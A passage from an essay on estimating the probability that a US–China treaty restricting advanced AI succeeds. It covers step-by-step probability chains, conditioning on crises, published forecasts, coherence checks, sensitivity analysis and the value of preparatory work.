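Soares recommends breaking both sides of a question into steps. Carlsmith had done this for the path to catastrophe, so Soares sketched a path to survival. It required that humanity have at least 20 years to prepare, that the technical problem be fairly easy, and that the research community take safety seriously. Someone trying to look suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to 22.5%. Together with a 5% chance of catastrophe, this leaves 72.5% unaccounted for, although humanity must either survive or not.

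Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but fairly objected that survival doesn't strictly need all three conditions. People make the same criticism of chains for catastrophe, and a forecaster who has written a chain for only one of these outcomes is less likely to think of it.

The same bias affects comparisons between a treaty and its alternatives. Suppose a sceptic divides a treaty's path into four steps but treats "AI companies will handle the risk themselves" as one, and gives each step a probability of 0.50. The treaty then has a 6% chance of success and the companies have a 50% chance. But the companies also have to recognise the danger, slow down while their rivals may not, find a solution in time and get everyone else to use it. At 0.50 each, those four steps also give 6%.

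Dividing only the path to catastrophe into stages makes a treaty look unnecessary. Someone who divides both that path and the path to a successful treaty, but no others, can conclude that a treaty would be both hopeless and pointless without having learned anything about AI or diplomacy.

### Four questions for a treaty forecast

Four questions catch most of these errors:

- Does the outcome really need every step?
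- Is each probability conditional on the steps before it?
- Could the outcome come about in another way?
- Would one piece of news change several of the probabilities?

Governments could ban superintelligence even if ControlAI failed to keep a good internal culture, because another group could lead the campaign or a crisis could be the main reason they act. ControlAI's six barriers apply to one organisation's plan, so multiplying the probabilities of overcoming them would understate the chance of a ban for any reason. The original treaty chain contained a similar mistake because it required detection even when every state complied. Correcting this raised the estimate from 3% to 7.2%.

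A forecaster's estimate for compliance is probably conditional on the earlier steps if she can say which governments signed the treaty and why. If her estimate doesn't change at all when she supposes that those steps have succeeded, she needs to give a reason beyond noting that all her figures are conditional.

States can also restrain themselves without a treaty. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea, and Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The two sides withdrew thousands of warheads, but with no treaty or inspectors, nobody could fully confirm what Moscow did. If such restraint had a 5% chance of working for AI, independent of the treaty's 7.2% chance, the chance that at least one would work would be 11.8%.

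Looking for other routes can make an estimate too high. Five independent routes with a 20% chance each give a 67% chance that at least one succeeds, and a forecaster who is uncomfortable assigning 2% to a far-fetched route can make almost any outcome look likely by listing enough of them.

Forecasters can test whether the links are dependent by asking if one piece of news would change several of their estimates. If American and Chinese scientists announced that they had jointly tested a reliable way to monitor chips, most forecasters would raise their estimates of adoption, compliance and detection together. Multiplying those estimates as if they were independent will then usually give too low a chance of success. A leaked draft with very strict limits would lower estimates of adoption and raise estimates of effectiveness, so multiplying the average estimates would overstate the chance of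 success.

A forecast can pass all four tests and still come out at 3%. Anyone who thinks 3% is too low has to name a link and argue that its probability should be higher.

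## Building an estimate whose links depend on each other

A forecaster can allow for dependence by estimating the chain separately for each situation that would change several links together, and then averaging. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the treaty's terms.
2. Name the few conditions that would move several links.
3. Estimate every link within each condition.
4. Multiply within each condition, then average the results, weighting each by the probability of its condition.
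5. Compare the answer with a direct estimate of the whole.

The forecaster first needs to choose a treaty text and set a deadline. The text could be the draft by Scher and colleagues or a much milder treaty, but one forecast can't cover both. If the United States and China signed something far weaker than the chosen text, she should count that as a failure of adoption and forecast the weaker treaty separately.

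For an AI treaty, the obvious conditions are a crisis, relations between the United States and China, and how easy verification turns out to be. Three yes-or-no conditions make eight combinations, which is a lot to estimate, so a forecaster may prefer a few scenarios that don't overlap and together cover every possibility. A workshop by the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, began this way. The organisers described four possible states of the world in 2030 and combined such scenarios with forecasts from experts and professional forecasters.

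The weights in the fourth step have to be probabilities, but some published figures that look like probabilities aren't. In the regular survey of AI experts presented in *Introducing LEAP*, respondents estimated what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best description of reality. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose "rapid progress" doesn't necessarily think that rapid progress has a 30% chance.

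The direct estimate works best as a check if the forecaster writes it down before she calculates anything. Otherwise she will probably adjust it to match the calculated result.

### The running example with a crisis

The invented crisis figures can now go into the repaired formula, which counts detection only when a state cheats. The chance that others stop a detected violation is 0.60 throughout.

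- In a crisis: 0.60 × (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.60) × 0.70 = 0.371
- Without a crisis: 0.10 × (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.60) × 0.45 = 0.030
- Overall: 0.20 × 0.371 + 0.80 × 0.030 = 0.098

| Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Original product of four averages | 3.0% |
| Repaired formula, no dependence | 7.2% |
| Repaired formula, crisis helps every link | 9.8% |
| Repaired formula, crisis leaves effectiveness at 0.2 | 5.2% |

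In the last row, crises come too late to help, and effectiveness is 0.575 in ordinary times. Dependence raises the estimate above 7.2% only if effectiveness in a crisis is more than about 0.41.

Correcting the formula changed the answer more than dependence did, so a forecaster with limited time should check her formula first.

If her direct estimate had been 30%, it would have conflicted with her other figures, which would total only 22% even if every crisis led to a successful treaty. She could resolve the conflict by deciding that a crisis is more likely than 20%, that a treaty has a much better chance than 3% in ordinary times, or that her direct estimate was too high. The comparison doesn't show which of these is right, and she doesn't have to trust the calculation over her direct estimate.

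### Success with and without a crisis

In the favourable case, the treaty has a 37% chance of success if there is a crisis and a 3% chance if there isn't. About three quarters of the overall chance of success comes from scenarios with a crisis.

The average of 9.8% is the right number for a bet made today. It is less useful for almost any other purpose, because by the end of the forecast period a crisis will either have happened or not. The estimate is far too low if a crisis happens and about three times too high if none does.

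The forecaster can also use the two conditional figures to update her estimate after years without a crisis. Suppose she thinks a crisis is equally likely at any time, and half the period passes without one. The probability of a crisis in the remaining half is then about 11%, which lowers her overall estimate to 6.6% even if she changes nothing else.

Two people can agree on the 9.8% estimate and disagree about what to do. Someone who thinks the chance depends on whether there is a crisis has a strong reason to keep money or staff in reserve for one, while someone who thinks the chance is the same either way has no reason to.

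### Asking people for conditional probabilities

Few people have conditional probabilities ready to give. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to elicit them. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability a good deal. For each event, they gave a new probability of extinction supposing it had happened. A diagram of these answers is called a conditional tree.

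The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated the chance of each event and how likely they would think extinction was if the event did or didn't happen. FRI then ranked the questions by value of information, meaning how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her estimate. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews scored on average nine times as high as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms (p = .025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they scored eleven times as high, but that difference could be due to chance.

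This is fairly good evidence that interviews produce questions forecasters find informative, but not that the conditional probabilities are accurate. Their accuracy depends on whether people change their minds by the amount they predicted, and the first questions don't resolve until 2030. The sample was also tiny, and participants spent at most a minute on each forecast. Even the best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and drawing an ineffectual response, would reduce the average superforecaster's uncertainty by only about 6%.

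Value of information is still a sensible guide to which conditions belong in a treaty forecast. A simple version measures how far learning whether a condition will occur would move the estimate on average. Learning whether there will be a crisis would move the 9.8% estimate by 11 percentage points. Learning whether an event with a 1% chance will occur would move it by only 1.4 points, even if the event would raise the estimate to 80%, so the forecaster can leave that event out.

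Conditional questions can also show where people disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 generalist forecasters and experts, some very worried about AI and others sceptical. They looked for events by 2030 that would bring their views together, but one of the best they found would close only about 5% of the gap on average. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests putting one's own probabilities into someone else's structure. A sceptic could do this with the crisis calculation to find out whether she disagrees about how often crises happen, what governments do in them, or whether the resulting treaty would work.

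### Checking that the numbers fit together

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) defines a set of probabilities as coherent if a single probability measure could have produced all of them. Suppose a forecaster gives a crisis a 20% chance, and gives the treaty a 37% chance of success if the crisis happens and 3% if it doesn't. These figures imply a 9.8% chance of success overall. If she also puts the overall chance at 15%, her figures are incoherent and at least one has to change.

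Incoherence makes forecasts less accurate under the usual ways of scoring them. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that states adopt a treaty and an 80% chance that they don't, and her penalty is the sum of the squared errors. Her penalty is 1.13 if they adopt it and 0.13 if they don't. With 25% and 75%, it would have been lower in both cases, at 1.125 and 0.125. But a forecaster can be coherent and still wrong about everything, so coherence is a weak test.

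How the questions are presented also affects coherence, at least for AI models. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) collected models' probabilities for the next day's return on a financial asset. Showing one model, GPT-OSS-120B, all the possible events together removed most of its incoherence, while averaging its answers helped only modestly. People may respond differently, but a forecaster loses nothing by putting all her conditional figures on one page.

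### Published forecasts of an AI agreement

Several forecasts of a US–China agreement on AI were public by 2025. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* asks whether both countries will sign such a treaty before certain years. Nineteen people had answered by January 2025. By August the forecast probabilities were much lower, as Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* shows. Forecasts on a related question, Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), were lower still in July.

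| Question | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed by both (January 2025) | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| Signed by both (August 2025) | 26% | 40% | 50% |
| Both are parties (July 2025) | 19% | 30% | 40% |

The figures for parties are lower, as they should be, because states normally sign a treaty before they become parties to it. The two sets of forecasts imply that if both countries signed before 2030, there would be roughly a 73% chance that both were parties by then. That seems high, given that the United States signed the comprehensive test ban in 1996 and has never ratified it. But the two groups of forecasters were small and may have differed, and some forecasters may have had in mind an agreement that doesn't need the Senate's approval.

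The wording covers "any" treaty that controls or monitors AI development, so a mild one would count. The equivalent figures for the MIRI draft should be much lower. Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021), which concerns a narrower ban on autonomous weapons, stood at 5% for the years before 2031 in a copy of the page from October 2025. All these forecasts predate the incidents and summits of 2026.

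One forecast did condition on relations between the two countries. Metaculus' *US-China AI Treaty?* put the chance of a treaty at 1% if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and at 5% otherwise. The condition came true and no treaty followed. Metaculus therefore annulled the 5% forecast, so its accuracy can't be tested. Every conditional pair has this problem, since only one of the two situations can occur. The difference between 1% and 5% is also weak evidence because it comes from only eleven forecasters. And even a real difference wouldn't show that banning TikTok would prevent a treaty, because a ban could just be a sign of bad relations.

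In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report on a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which received 362 responses from foreign policy experts between April and June 2026. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident would make international governance of AI more coherent by 2035, and 9% expected it to have minimal effect. More than half thought a conflict between the United States and China would fragment governance.

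These answers support including both a crisis and US–China relations in the list of conditions. The respondents agreed on a direction but gave no probability of a treaty, so their answers don't provide numbers for the estimate. Their starting expectation was also low, averaging 32 on a scale where 100 meant fully coherent governance. More than 60% expected an accident to concentrate advanced AI in fewer hands, which could give inspectors fewer developers to watch.

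Chinese and American specialists have made similar judgements in words. In Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University doubted that the two governments would agree on concrete joint steps and said agreement "might also need some accident or crisis". VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September summit's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship allows.

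There is better evidence on how likely a crisis is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a major harm event as one in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. In a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 62%. If one happens, the median expert saw a 25% chance of it coming by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these conditional chances by 62% gives about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035, although the product of two medians is only an approximation.

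The invented 20% therefore looks reasonable for a forecast that ends in the early 2030s. With 31% and everything else unchanged, the total would be 13.6%. But a crisis under this definition could involve only fifty deaths, which might not frighten two great powers into a strict treaty. Respondents thought cyberattacks were among the most likely causes, and an attack could push governments to race instead, so anyone who takes the crisis probability from this survey should also reconsider the 0.60 for adoption.

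### What preparation is worth

Raising the probability of one link raises the chance of success by the size of the increase multiplied by the probabilities of the other links. In the example, raising the probability of adoption by 0.10 adds 6.2 percentage points to the chance of success in a crisis and 3.0 points without one, because the other links are more probable in a crisis.

The same arithmetic applies to work done before a crisis. Suppose the crisis figures assume that someone has already drafted a strict text and tested the verification methods. Without a text, governments would often settle for something weaker, so the chance that they adopt the strict treaty in a crisis falls from 0.60 to 0.30. Without tested methods, detection falls from 0.70 to 0.30 and compliance from 0.80 to 0.40. The overall chance of success is then:

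| | Verification untested | Verification tested |
|---|---|---|
| No text ready | 4.6% | 6.1% |
| Text ready | 6.7% | 9.8% |

Drafting the text adds 2.1 points if verification is untested and 3.7 if it is tested. Doing both adds 5.3 points, more than the sum of what each adds alone. A funder who assessed each of the two projects as if nobody would do the other would undervalue them.

If crises come too late for the restrictions to work, preparation is worth much less. With effectiveness in a crisis at 0.20, doing both adds only 1.5 points.

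In this example, raising the chance of adoption by 0.10 in ordinary times would add 2.4 points to the total, while the same increase in crises would add only 1.2 points, because crises account for only a fifth of the probability. Preparing for a crisis is therefore better than campaigning now only if the increase is far easier to get in a crisis. That seems plausible, since Scher and colleagues have already written a full draft, while doubling the chance that two rivals sign it in ordinary times would take a large change in politics.

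Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before an incident channel could work, both governments would need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents at home. They would also have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one government notifies the other.

### More conditions and more guesses

An obvious objection is that this approach replaces a few guesses with many. The original chain needed four numbers. The version with a crisis needs ten, and a version with three yes-or-no conditions and separate figures for everything would need 47. Nobody has data for most of these numbers, and a forecaster who can choose 47 of them freely can get any answer she likes.

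Leaving out the conditions and multiplying the averages is still a guess, because it assumes that a crisis would change nothing. That assumption is less plausible than most of the figures in the crisis column. A forecaster can use sensitivity analysis to find which guesses matter, varying one number at a time over a range she finds believable and recalculating the total.

| Number varied | Range | Total |
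|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crisis | 0.10 to 0.40 | 6.4% to 16.7% |
| Adoption in a crisis | 0.30 to 0.80 | 6.1% to 12.3% |
| Effectiveness in a crisis | 0.20 to 0.90 | 4.5% to 12.0% |
| Compliance in a crisis | 0.40 to 0.90 | 7.9% to 10.3% |
| Response, with or without a crisis | 0.20 to 0.90 | 9.1% to 10.4% |
| Detection in a crisis | 0.30 to 0.90 | 9.4% to 10.0% |

She should spend her time on the first three rows. Detection looks unimportant only because the calculation holds compliance fixed. Lowering detection to 0.30 and compliance to 0.40 together reduces the total to 6.7%.

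She can use the same method to decide when to stop adding conditions. Suppose she assumes that US–China relations are good in half of crises and bad in the other half. When relations are good, the probability of adoption is 0.90 and of compliance 0.90; when they are bad, the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.70. The averages are the same as before, and the total rises only from 9.8% to 10.1%. She can leave this condition out unless she needs to know how relations affect a particular decision.

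Varying one number at a time can make a forecast look more certain than it is, because errors in the links are often correlated. The total is 3.3% if the first three rows are all at their low values and 27% if they are all at their high values. The ranges are guesses too, and varying the numbers can't reveal a mistake in the formula.
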